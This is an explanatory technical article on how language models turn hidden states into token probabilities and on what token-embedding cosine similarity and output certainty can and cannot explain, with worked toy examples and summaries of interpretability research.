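# Token embedding similarity and output certainty as explanations of language model predictions

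## How does a language model assign a probability to each token?

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. Each token has an embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. To get the probabilities, the model computes a vector from the text so far and compares it with token embeddings. A chatbot writes a reply by repeating these steps, adding one token each time.

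People often use two quantities from this operation to explain why a model produced a certain word. One is the similarity of token embeddings. If the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" point in nearly the same direction, that seems to explain why the model uses the words interchangeably. The other is the certainty of the output, which is high when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Both are easy to compute for anyone who has the model's weights. How much they explain depends on how the model calculates probabilities from the text, and the last part of that calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

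### From text to the final hidden state

A tokeniser, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. Vocabularies are large. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives a vocabulary size of 151,669 tokens for Qwen3, a family of openly downloadable models. Each ID corresponds to a row in a table, and that row is the token's input embedding. The row is the same in every sentence, so "bank" enters the model as the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money.

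In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer applies two steps at every position in the text. An attention step gathers context from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then processes the accumulated information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps as additions to a running vector that starts as the input embedding. The value of that vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. Researchers also try to interpret the hidden states of earlier layers, but the model computes its prediction directly from only the last one.

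Before scoring tokens, the model normalises this last state by rescaling the vector to a standard length and then multiplying each entry by a learned factor. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) write the final step as softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)), where h_L is the output of the last layer, LN is the normalisation and W_U is a table with one output embedding for each token in the vocabulary. From here on, h means the final hidden state after normalisation.

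### Logits, softmax and temperature

A token's output embedding, w, has as many entries as h. The token's raw score, its logit, is the dot product of the two: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The same number has a geometric form,

logit of a = h·w_a = |h| × |w_a| × cos θ

where |h| and |w_a| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. The cosine is the familiar cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length. So it is a bit misleading to picture the model as looking for the token "nearest" to its hidden state. A token can score well by pointing the right way, and it can also score well by being long.

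Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

P(a) = exp(h·w_a) / (sum of exp(h·w_v) over every token v)

The denominator sums over every token, so a token's probability can fall even if its own logit doesn't change, because another token's logit rose.

An invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two entries illustrates this. Its state h is (2, 1) after a sentence about pets and (2, −1) after a sentence about garages.

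| Token | Output embedding | Logit at h = (2, 1) | Probability | Logit at h = (2, −1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.10 |
| kitten | (1, 0.8) | 2.8 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| car | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.07 | 3 | 0.77 |

From the pet sentence to the other context, the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten" both fall, and the probability of "car" rises by their combined decrease. In the pet sentence, the vector for "kitten" has a higher cosine similarity to h than the vector for "cat" (0.98 against 0.95), but "cat" gets a higher probability because its vector is longer.

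Whoever runs the model can still change these probabilities by setting the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the pet sentence gives 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01; at T = 2 it gives 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The ranking never changes, but low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token and high ones spread it towards an even split. Entropy and every other measure of certainty therefore depend on T as well as on the model.

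To produce text, the software draws a token at random with these probabilities as weights, appends it and runs the model again. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) give the example of the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?", where the first draw may return "David" and the next "Fincher". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in turn. This product shrinks quickly, with fifty tokens at 0.8 each giving about 0.000014, which is one practical reason people in this field mostly work with logarithms.

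### What decides between two tokens

Logarithms also make the comparison of two tokens very simple. Divide P(a) by P(b) and the big denominator cancels, which leaves exp(h·w_a − h·w_b). Take the logarithm, and the log-odds of a against b are

log [P(a) / P(b)] = h·(w_a − w_b)

The log-odds between two tokens don't depend on any other token in the vocabulary. The embeddings of "cat" and "kitten" differ by (0, 0.2), so their log-odds are 0.2 after the pet sentence and −0.2 after the garage sentence. The embeddings of "cat" and "car" differ by (0, 2), so their log-odds change from 2 to −2.

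The right-hand side is again a dot product, hence equal to |h| × |w_a − w_b| times a cosine, and no cosine lies outside −1 to 1. That gives a bound:

|log-odds of a against b| ≤ |h| × |w_a − w_b|

Two tokens with nearly equal output embeddings therefore get nearly equal probabilities in every context, which is about the strongest guarantee that embeddings alone can give. In the example, |h| is about 2.24. For a state of that length, the log-odds of "cat" against "kitten" must lie between -0.45 and 0.45, so neither token can be more than 1.6 times as likely as the other.

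It is easy to overrate, though. "Nearly equal" has to mean small compared with 1/|h|, and in real models h is long. Ferrando and colleagues note that normalisation brings a vector with d entries to a length of √d, which for 4,096 entries is 64 before the learned adjustments. Two output embeddings 0.01 apart then have log-odds of at most 0.64, or odds of less than 2 to 1. At a distance of 0.1 the bound allows odds of 600 to 1, which guarantees next to nothing. (Actual log-odds usually stay well under the bound, since h would have to point exactly along the difference to reach it.)

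Unlike a small distance, a high cosine between two output embeddings does not keep their tokens' probabilities close. If we add a fourth token, "CAT", with output embedding (3, 3), its cosine with "cat" is exactly 1. But after the pet sentence its logit is 9, while that of "cat" is 3, so "CAT" is about 400 times as likely. Output embeddings in real models also differ in length, in ways that are hard to guess. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens which models such as GPT-2 rarely generate tend to have longer output embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that, early in the training of OLMo-1B, length increased with a token's frequency up to roughly 10,000 occurrences in the sample, then decreased.

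Another problem with cosines, which follows from the same identity, is that they can change a great deal while the model's probabilities stay the same. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that h and the differences between output embeddings determine the whole distribution, so adding the same vector to every output embedding changes no probability. For example, adding (0, 5) to the embeddings of all three tokens in the table raises the cosine between "cat" and "car" from 0 to 0.997.

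The bound does not hold in reverse, so equal probabilities in a single context are not evidence of similar embeddings. For example, if the hidden state is (2, 0), then "cat", "kitten" and "car" all get a logit of 2 and a probability of one third.

All this assumes the standard output step with a single softmax. Some models add a fixed bias to each logit, which shifts the log-odds by a constant and extends the bound by the same amount. In other designs, the identity does not hold. In *onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) score the vocabulary with two different tables, apply a softmax to each and average the two distributions with a weight that depends on the current token. The ratio of two probabilities is then a ratio of sums, and the softmax denominators no longer cancel. They use two tables because a single softmax, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a hidden state of a few thousand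 numbers, cannot produce every combination of distributions across contexts. Their design had a lower prediction error in 11 of 12 comparisons on models of up to a billion parameters. This is promising, but the design is still experimental, and each model was trained only once.

### One table of embeddings or two

Every w above is an output embedding, and each token also has an input embedding. Models that use the same vector for both are called "tied", and models with two separate tables are called "untied".

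The case for tying input and output embeddings goes back to *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), which found that tying improved the predictions of several language models of the time. Tying also saves memory, especially in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that embeddings make up over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of research models, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Current practice roughly reflects this difference. The Qwen Team ties the embeddings in Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate in those with 8 billion or more. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited 291 repositories of openly available models and counted 101 tied and 190 untied. The untied models include large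 recent ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss-120b.

In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors have little similarity. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds them largely orthogonal in several models, and Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B. The cosine could be this low even if one table were a rotated copy of the other, so Lopardo and colleagues also fitted the best linear map from one table to the other. This raised the average cosine only to 0.574.

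The researchers also tested which role a vector matches more closely when it has to fill both. After the same kind of fitting, the table of a tied OLMo-1B had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output embeddings and 0.525 with its input embeddings. The two models were trained on different versions of their dataset, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable, but a second pair of models showed the same ordering. This is probably because the shared table receives much stronger corrections from the output side early in training. When the researchers scaled up the corrections from the input side, the bias towards the output role shrank.

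Liu and colleagues document the extreme case, in which a token never occurs in the training text of an untied model. Its input embedding receives no corrections, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, reduces it to almost nothing. The output embedding still receives corrections, because the softmax denominator includes every token at every step. Of 979 such tokens that they sampled, 901 still had output embeddings of ordinary length (at least 0.3 times the median). The shrinking doesn't change the direction of the input embedding, so a cosine computed from it would look normal but reflect little more than the vector's random starting values.

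Saying that two tokens "have similar embeddings" is therefore incomplete without specifying the input or output embedding table. The log-odds bound applies only to output embeddings.

### Describing, predicting and causing

A similarity score or a certainty score can support claims of quite different strength. The weakest is a description, a claim that the number is true of the model or its output. For example, saying that "kitten" had a probability of 0.42 is a safe description if it names the right thing. Keeling and Street discuss researchers who give a model a statement, ask "True or False?" and treat a 75% probability on the token "True" as 75% confidence in the statement. The number describes the token, and in their view it is an open question whether the model has any corresponding degree of belief.

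A quantity can also predict results that nobody has observed yet. For example, a small distance between two tokens' output embeddings predicts that their probabilities will stay close in the next context too, and this is mathematically guaranteed. Most predictions of this kind have no such guarantee and have to be tested on new cases.

Saying that a quantity caused the output adds the claim that the output would have been different if the quantity had been different. Researchers usually test this with an intervention, which means changing the quantity and checking whether the output changes.

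An embedding can help predict a token's average probability even if the model doesn't use that embedding to compute the token's logit. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) ran several models over 8,192 text samples, averaged the probability of each token, and tested how well a linear formula could predict the logarithm of that average from the token's embedding. In GPT-J, which has separate input and output embeddings, the output embeddings accounted for 88% of the variation. The input embeddings accounted for 66%, even though a token's input embedding plays no part in computing its own logit unless the token is already in the prompt.

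Cho and colleagues then edited the output embeddings of ten randomly chosen tokens along the direction the formula had found, aiming to multiply or divide each token's average probability by a chosen factor of up to 20. In the smallest GPT-2, the result was typically off target by a factor of about 1.2, compared with a factor of 3 when they made no edit. Edits with the direction's entries shuffled did no better than no edit. The shuffled control is the most important comparison, because any change to an output embedding is bound to have some effect. In the largest GPT-2, the edits were much less precise, off target by a factor of nearly 2. The results also concern averages over thousands of texts, so they don't explain why GPT-2 preferred one word to another in a particular sentence.

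An explanation of a single output is faithful if it reports what actually produced that output, and a plausible explanation can fail to do this. For example, it would be plausible but unfaithful to say that the invented model gave "kitten" a high probability because "kitten" resembles "cat". The cosine between their output embeddings is 0.99, but the vector for "cat" does not enter the logit of "kitten". It affects the probability of "kitten" only through the softmax denominator, which lowers that probability. Deleting "cat" from the vocabulary raises the probability of "kitten" after the pet sentence from 0.42 to 0.86. The similarity correctly describes why the two words rise and fall together, but h made them both likely. A faithful explanation would have to go back to the words in the prompt and the layers that turned h in their direction.

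## What does it mean when two tokens have similar embeddings?

A model's embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them slightly after each prediction. The adjustments depend on the text around each token, so tokens that appear in similar text tend to end up with similar embeddings. In the 1950s, linguists proposed the distributional hypothesis, that words that occur in similar surroundings have similar meanings. Next-token prediction makes this idea precise, but its main weakness remains, since words with opposite meanings often occur in the same surroundings.

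### How training moves the vectors

In training, the model reads real text and predicts each next token, and the software then changes the weights to make the actual next token more likely. For output embeddings, the rule is short. If the final hidden state is h, training moves the output embedding of each token v by a small multiple of

(1 − P(v))·h if v came next, or −P(v)·h if it did not.

Suppose the pet sentence from the invented model continues with "kitten". The training step then moves the embedding of "kitten" by 0.58h, that of "cat" by −0.51h and that of "car" by −0.07h, all scaled down by the same small factor. This step pushes "cat" and "kitten" apart because they compete for the same position. The next pet sentence may continue with "cat", which would move these two embeddings in the opposite directions. Over a corpus, each output embedding builds up a weighted sum of the hidden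 states of contexts, with positive weights for the contexts that came before its token. Tokens that appear after similar contexts therefore build up similar sums.

A correction to an input embedding has to pass back through all the layers, so the full rule is messy. But because each layer only adds to the running vector, a direct path leads from the input embedding to the final hidden state. Along this path, and ignoring normalisation, training moves the input embedding of the token just read by a small multiple of

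w_next − (sum of P(v)·w_v over every token v)

Training moves a token's input embedding towards the output embedding of the token that came next and away from the average of all output embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Two tokens therefore get similar input embeddings when similar tokens come after them.

The articles "a" and "an", for example, appear after much the same contexts, so their output embeddings should be similar. But different words follow them, which should keep their input embeddings further apart.

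### Testing the link on controlled data

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derived approximate versions of both rules and tested them first on addition problems whose statistics they could control. In each problem, the model had to add a starting number and two "anchors" from 11 to 20. To the model, these numbers were just arbitrary tokens.

In the first version, larger anchors led to larger answers, and the anchors' input embeddings soon became numerically ordered, with higher cosine similarity between closer numbers. In the second, Yao and Xu chose the starting numbers so that every anchor had the same distribution of answers. The order still appeared, but more slowly, because different anchors appeared with different starting numbers.

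The third version removed both differences by using modular addition, in which sums that pass the top of the range start again from the bottom. A linear model, which only adds up the input embeddings, failed to learn the task. It gave all ten anchors nearly the same direction, even though adding 11 and adding 20 lead to different answers. A model with a nonlinear layer did learn the task, and its anchors were in order again. Their embeddings depended on which starting numbers accompanied each anchor for a given answer. So next-token statistics only partly shape the embeddings in a model that can combine its inputs.

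Yao and Xu trained small language models with the Qwen2.5 architecture (12 layers, vectors of 512 numbers) on five parts of the Pile, a public text collection: research preprints, biomedical papers, Wikipedia, web pages and mathematics exercises. For each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each corpus, they counted how often every token came next. They then compared the cosine between two tokens' next-token frequencies with the cosine between their input embeddings. For output embeddings, they used the frequencies of the previous token instead. The frequency cosines and embedding cosines were correlated, and for input embeddings the match was much closer among pairs with high embedding similarity. Models with the Llama 2 architecture gave similar results.

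In the mathematics exercises, for example, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" occur as denominators, most often just before "\*" or ")". Their next-token frequencies are very similar, and so are their input embeddings. The token "/e" never occurs in that corpus, and its embedding is not close to the others. Since "/e" also starts with a slash, the shared slash can't explain why the other four have similar embeddings.

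Yao and Xu also used general text to estimate the embedding geometry of Qwen2.5-3B, a model they had not trained. Because this model uses the same embeddings for input and output, they added the next-token and previous-token frequencies together. The estimate reproduced the main groups of similar tokens and the numerical order of the digits 0 to 9. They warn that the method may not work for other models, since it depends on the random starting values and the actual training data. Their theory for language models also leaves out attention, so it connects a token only to its immediate neighbours in the text.

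### Where the vectors end up

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) studied the end point of training. In their theory, the directions of the vectors depend on which tokens ever follow each context in the training text, but not on how often they do.

The reason is a difference between rare and absent tokens. Take a context that continues with "cat" nine times out of ten and with "dog" once. To match these frequencies, the model needs log-odds of log 9, or about 2.2, between the two words. A token that never follows the context should have a probability of zero, but softmax can only approach zero as the token's logit falls further and further behind. The gap between tokens that occur and tokens that don't therefore keeps growing, while the gap between "cat" and "dog" stays at 2.2. In symbols, the table of logits approaches

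L ≈ L_in + R·L_mm, with R growing without limit

where L_in holds the frequencies and L_mm depends only on the yes-or-no table. Eventually the second part dominates, and it alone fixes the directions of the vectors.

In a second context, "dog" might come next nine times out of ten and "cat" once. The same two words follow both contexts, so the cosine between the two hidden states approaches 1. The model still gives "cat" the higher probability in the first context and "dog" in the second, because the hidden states still differ, but the difference that decides between the words has become tiny relative to the vectors' lengths. In a simple approximation by Zhao and colleagues, the similarity of two words' output embeddings reflects how much the contexts that allow one word overlap with those that allow the other.

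The assumptions are strong. The model must be able to place each context's vector anywhere, unconstrained by its architecture, and the vectors must have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Training must also continue until the loss reaches the lowest value the corpus permits, with the penalty on large weights shrinking to zero. Zhao and colleagues roughly met these conditions with a four-layer transformer, 104 tokens, 128-entry vectors and about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories, and the trained geometry resembled the prediction. A large model has over 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand entries per vector. Most long contexts also occur only once in its training text, so the list of tokens that follow each one contains a single token.

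The two theories seem to disagree about frequencies because they describe different stages of training. Yao and Xu's approximation fits early training best, while Zhao and colleagues describe a limit that large models don't reach. Real embeddings probably lie between the two. In both theories, similarity comes from where tokens occur, and no separate term represents what they mean.

### What the nearest neighbours look like

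Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, list neighbours from GPT-2-medium, a tied model. A selection:

| Token | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| East | east, Eastern, West, Northeast, South |
| But | BUT, Yet, However, nevertheless |
| police | Police, cops, Officers, RCMP, NYPD |
| Nissan | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota, Honda |
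| 56 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| 2018 | 2019, 2017, 2020 |
| Z | ze, zag, zig, zipper |
| ussed | uss, ussions, untled, Magikarp |

A token's nearest neighbours often include its capitalised forms, its inflections and words of the same kind, as expected if interchangeable tokens have similar embeddings. Spelling variants such as "color" and "colour" should be close for the same reason. There is less reason to expect translations to be close, because "cat" and "Katze" are rarely followed by the same token. They could become neighbours only indirectly, if the English and German words around them already had similar embeddings. Some tokens, especially fragments such as "ussed", have neighbours with no obvious connection to them.

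*Representational Capacity* examined the input embeddings of dozens of models and found that much of the high similarity is between forms of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Words related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", tend to have less similar embeddings.

### How close a neighbour usually is

In most large recent models, a randomly chosen pair of input embeddings is nearly orthogonal, with a cosine close to zero. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, measured the input embeddings of eight models. They sampled 4,096 tokens from each and compared them with nearly the whole vocabulary. These are four of the eight:

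| Model | Average cosine of a pair | Pairs within 0.1 of zero | Average cosine of the nearest neighbour | Neighbours above 0.3 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 99.9% | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 99.9% | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 5.0 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 98.8% | 0.49 | 12.3 |

A nearest neighbour with a cosine of 0.23 is much closer than chance would produce, even though 0.23 looks low. Among 130,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest one to a given token would typically have a cosine of about 0.07.

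Older models look quite different. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) also measured input embeddings and found an average cosine between tokens of 0.27 in GPT-2, 0.31 in GPT-2-medium and 0.44 in one version of BERT. A cosine of 0.31 is therefore average for two tokens in GPT-2-medium, but in Qwen3-8B it is higher than most tokens have with their nearest neighbour. A score means little without the distribution of scores for the same model, and token frequency, scaling and a few dominant dimensions can distort it further.

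The cosine that counts as unusually high depends not only on a model's age but also on whether the model is tied, meaning it uses one table for both input and output embeddings. *Representational Capacity* set the threshold for unusual similarity at two standard deviations above the average cosine, which is 0.06 for the untied Qwen3-8B and 0.21 for the tied Qwen3-4B. Nearly all models with thresholds above 0.2 are tied, though gpt-oss-120b is untied and reaches 0.23. In untied models, the output embeddings also have a noticeably different distribution from the input embeddings. The finding that most pairs are nearly orthogonal comes from input tables, so it would be a mistake to use those cosines in the bound on log-odds, which applies to output tables.

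### Models in the same family share much of this geometry

If the training text shapes the embeddings, models trained on similar text should have similar geometry even when their sizes and random starting values differ. Lee and colleagues tested this within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, comparing only models that share a tokeniser. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the results between models. Most correlations were high. The larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output embeddings, had high correlations for the output embeddings but low ones for the input embeddings. Correlations were also low in the Gemma 2 family, and Lee and colleagues don't know why.

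Local neighbourhoods matched more widely. For each token, Lee and colleagues found the combination of its ten nearest neighbours that best reconstructs its embedding, then compared these combinations across models. They were very similar for most tokens, in both the input and output embeddings of Llama 3 and in the other two families. The exceptions may be tokens that hardly occurred in training and kept their random starting values. These results are consistent with the geometry coming from the training corpus, but the researchers had no access to the training data and only assume that it overlaps within a family.

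### Embeddings also carry spelling

The neighbours of "Z" in GPT-2-medium have little in common apart from a letter. This is a bit surprising, since a model receives tokens as ID numbers, not letters. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained one linear probe for each letter of the alphabet on the input embeddings of GPT-J, an older open model. Each probe is a direction chosen so that the embeddings of tokens beginning with that letter point along it more than other embeddings do. Picking the probe with the highest cosine similarity to a token's embedding gave the correct first letter for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with about 96.7% when GPT-J was prompted to name the letter.

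To check whether GPT-J uses these directions, MW and JB removed each embedding's component along the correct letter's probe and ran the prompt again. GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of tokens. In half of the errors, it named the token's second letter, which suggests that the directions have some role. But the removal was incomplete. For 74% of tokens, the correct letter's probe still had the highest cosine afterwards, because the cosines with the other 25 were negative. The experiment shows that spelling can be read from the embeddings, but not how GPT-J reads it. A high cosine between two tokens' embeddings may therefore partly reflect shared letters.

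### Opposites, numbers and answer letters

"West" is among the nearest neighbours of "East" in GPT-2-medium because both words come before "coast" and "Germany" and after "the wind blew from the". Antonyms usually differ in one respect and are alike in the rest, including grammar, topic and the words that typically appear near them. Similarly, 56 and 57, or 2018 and 2019, fit the same sentences but change their meaning. The extreme case is the anchors in the linear model's modular addition, which affect every sum differently but have almost the same direction.

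Answer letters in multiple-choice tests should also have similar embeddings. "A", "B", "C" and "D" all follow "The correct answer is", and over many tests each is right about equally often. What each letter means depends entirely on the question, so a fixed embedding can't contain it. In measured embeddings, the denominators "/a" to "/d" are neighbours because their letters are interchangeable in the training text.

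A model can still tell two tokens apart when their embeddings are similar. Two output embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart. With a hidden state of length 64, the log-odds bound allows the model to favor one token over the other by more than a trillion to one.

### What a similarity score can support

A high cosine similarity between the embeddings of two well-trained tokens is decent evidence that the tokens appear in similar contexts in the training text. In an untied model, which has separate input and output embedding tables, similarity in the input table suggests that similar text follows the two tokens, while similarity in the output table suggests that similar text precedes them. A low cosine similarity is weaker evidence that two tokens are used differently, because Yao and Xu found that embeddings matched usage much less closely among dissimilar pairs.

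Similarity could also help predict which tokens a model will confuse, but that needs testing on many prompts. It can't explain an individual prediction. For example, the cosine between the embeddings of "East" and "West" is the same whether a model completes "The sun rises in the" with "East" or "West", so their similarity doesn't explain either answer.

Lee and colleagues found the same thing in real models, using Llama 3. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests and so can answer the same prompt very differently. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings in each version, and the correlation between the two sets of similarities was close to 1. The changes that make the two versions answer differently hardly show up in the similarity of their token embeddings.

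## When does a similarity score mislead?

The cosines between a model's embeddings can also change completely while its answers stay exactly the same, which is the reverse of the Llama 3 result. So a similarity score depends partly on choices that don't affect the model's predictions. In real models, it also depends on other factors, such as how common a token is.

### Different cosines, same probabilities

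The output step uses only the dot product of the hidden state h and an output embedding w, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Replace every w with Aᵀw and every h with A⁻¹h. Then

(A⁻¹h)·(Aᵀw) = h·w

and every logit and every probability stays the same. The cosines between output embeddings generally don't, unless A only rotates, reflects or scales the whole space evenly. The invented model from the pet sentence shows how large the effect can be:

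| Version | cat | car | h | Logits of cat and car | Cosine of cat and car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Second coordinate of embeddings × 3 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |
| First coordinate of embeddings × 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |

"Cat" and "car" look unrelated, nearly opposite or very similar in three versions of a model that give the same output for every prompt. These versions use only mild stretches, and a suitable A can give any two embeddings any cosine between −1 and 1, unless they lie on one line through zero. A can't set the cosines of all pairs independently, because it has far fewer entries than a real vocabulary has pairs. The log-odds bound holds in every version, but its size, |h| × |w_cat − w_car|, is 4.5, 12.2 and 2.4 in the three rows, for the same log-odds of 2.

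Some geometric properties hold for every A. For example, if "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", it stays parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, certain kinds of linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. Angles and lengths can differ between such models, even if the only change is one vector added to all output embeddings.

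Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw the general conclusion in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a change to the weights preserves the model's function but alters some number, that number is a property of those particular weights, not of the function.

### The gain of the final layer

The final normalisation in a real transformer has learned scaling factors, called the gain g, which act as a version of A. If x is the rescaled state before the gain and w is a token's output embedding, the token's logit is the sum of g_i·x_i·w_i over all entries. An analyst can group the gain with x, which gives h and the raw output embeddings, or with w, which gives "folded" output embeddings with entries g_i·w_i. Both groupings produce the same logits, but the cosines between output embeddings differ. In the invented model, a gain of (1, 3) would change the cosine between "cat" and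 "car" from 0 for the raw embeddings to −0.8 for the folded ones.

The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a software library for analysing language models, has one function that merges the normalisation parameters into the next layer and another that centres the output embeddings. Two researchers who download the same model can therefore report different cosine similarities without either making a mistake, depending on whether they apply these functions. In a tied model, where the input and output embedding tables start out identical, merging the parameters also makes the tables differ.

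The probabilities don't determine which version is right. There is a modest case for folding, since x then has about the same length in every context and the embeddings contain all the learned scaling. But the choice is still a convention, and a cosine is hard to reproduce without knowing which convention was used.

### Does training settle on one geometry?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies the same ambiguity in simple linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model scores an item by the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. One common training objective penalises only the size of the product of the user and item matrices, so it doesn't change if a coordinate is stretched in the item vectors and shrunk by the same factor in the user vectors. In a special case with as many dimensions as items, one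 such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Another gives very different similarities but the same recommendations.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that three reasonable ways of stretching the embeddings gave very different results for which items were alike. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they tested only linear models.

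The existence of equivalent models may not matter in practice, because training produces only one set of weights, and in that set the neighbours of "police" are "cops" and "Officers". Steck and colleagues partly support this view. When the objective penalises the two tables separately, much as weight decay does, stretching a coordinate by s multiplies its share of one penalty by s² and divides its share of the other by s². Only one s minimises the total, so the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Whether this solution gives the best similarities remains an open question. The result also applies only loosely to language models, because h is computed by many layers rather than read from a table.

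In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) attributes the problem to how embeddings are trained, not to cosine similarity itself. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, the ambiguity never arises, because almost any stretch would change some of those lengths. But Bouhsine concedes that normalising afterwards doesn't repair embeddings from a model trained on dot products. This limitation applies to standard language models, since their logits are dot products with output embeddings of unequal length.

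The mostly high correlations that Lee and colleagues found within model families are better support for the reply. If training picked A at random, cosines from separately trained models would have little in common. But there were exceptions, so each model has to be checked. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model. They ask anyone who claims more to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say few people do.

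The output step does not guarantee that a token's neighbours will be sensible, so sensible neighbours are an empirical finding that may not hold for a particular embedding table or pair of tokens.

### Choosing a geometry for its meaning

Another option is to choose the geometry deliberately. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the same invariance. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it can't single out an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The paper proposes choosing one that gives perpendicular directions to concepts that can vary independently. A word can be English or French and male or female in any combination ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"), so the direction from English to French should be perpendicular to the direction from male to female. This requirement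 doesn't apply to English to French and English to Russian, because they can't vary independently.

To find such an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that learning whether a random vocabulary word is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between output embeddings and Cov(w) is the covariance of the output embeddings over the vocabulary. It amounts to "whitening" the embeddings, which means transforming them until they are equally spread out in every direction, and then using the ordinary dot product. The formula gives the same value for every choice of A, because the covariance changes along with the embeddings and the two changes cancel. It isn't the only candidate, however. The requirement leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues admit that they have no principle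 for choosing those numbers. They take the simplest option.

They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within pairs lined up with the concept's average direction much better than the differences between 100,000 random pairs did. Most directions for different concepts were also nearly perpendicular. When the researchers added a male-to-female vector to the final hidden state after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", but the log-odds between "King" and "king" did not change.

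The intervention is good evidence that these directions affect the output. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence, because whitening alone can produce them. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including places where it shouldn't occur. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the method to compare concepts of different languages. A near-zero score under this inner product is not very informative until it is compared with scores for unrelated or scrambled concepts.

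### A direction that all tokens share

Even if we accept the geometry that training happened to produce, cosines in it reflect more than usage. Suppose every embedding contains the same component m, and the embeddings are otherwise unrelated and of equal length. Then the average cosine b between random tokens equals the share of squared length that m contributes. A raw cosine of c shrinks to

(c − b) / (1 − b)

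once we remove m. GPT-2-medium has an average of 0.31 in its input table, so a raw cosine of 0.6 would become about 0.42, and a raw cosine of 0.31 would become zero. The technical name for a high average cosine is anisotropy.

The softmax is one likely source of anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions. Training pushes a token's output embedding away from the hidden state whenever another token comes next. Rare tokens receive almost only these pushes, so their embeddings share a component. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, review earlier studies that trace anisotropy to this process. One of those studies found that subtracting the average vector removed nearly all of the anisotropy.

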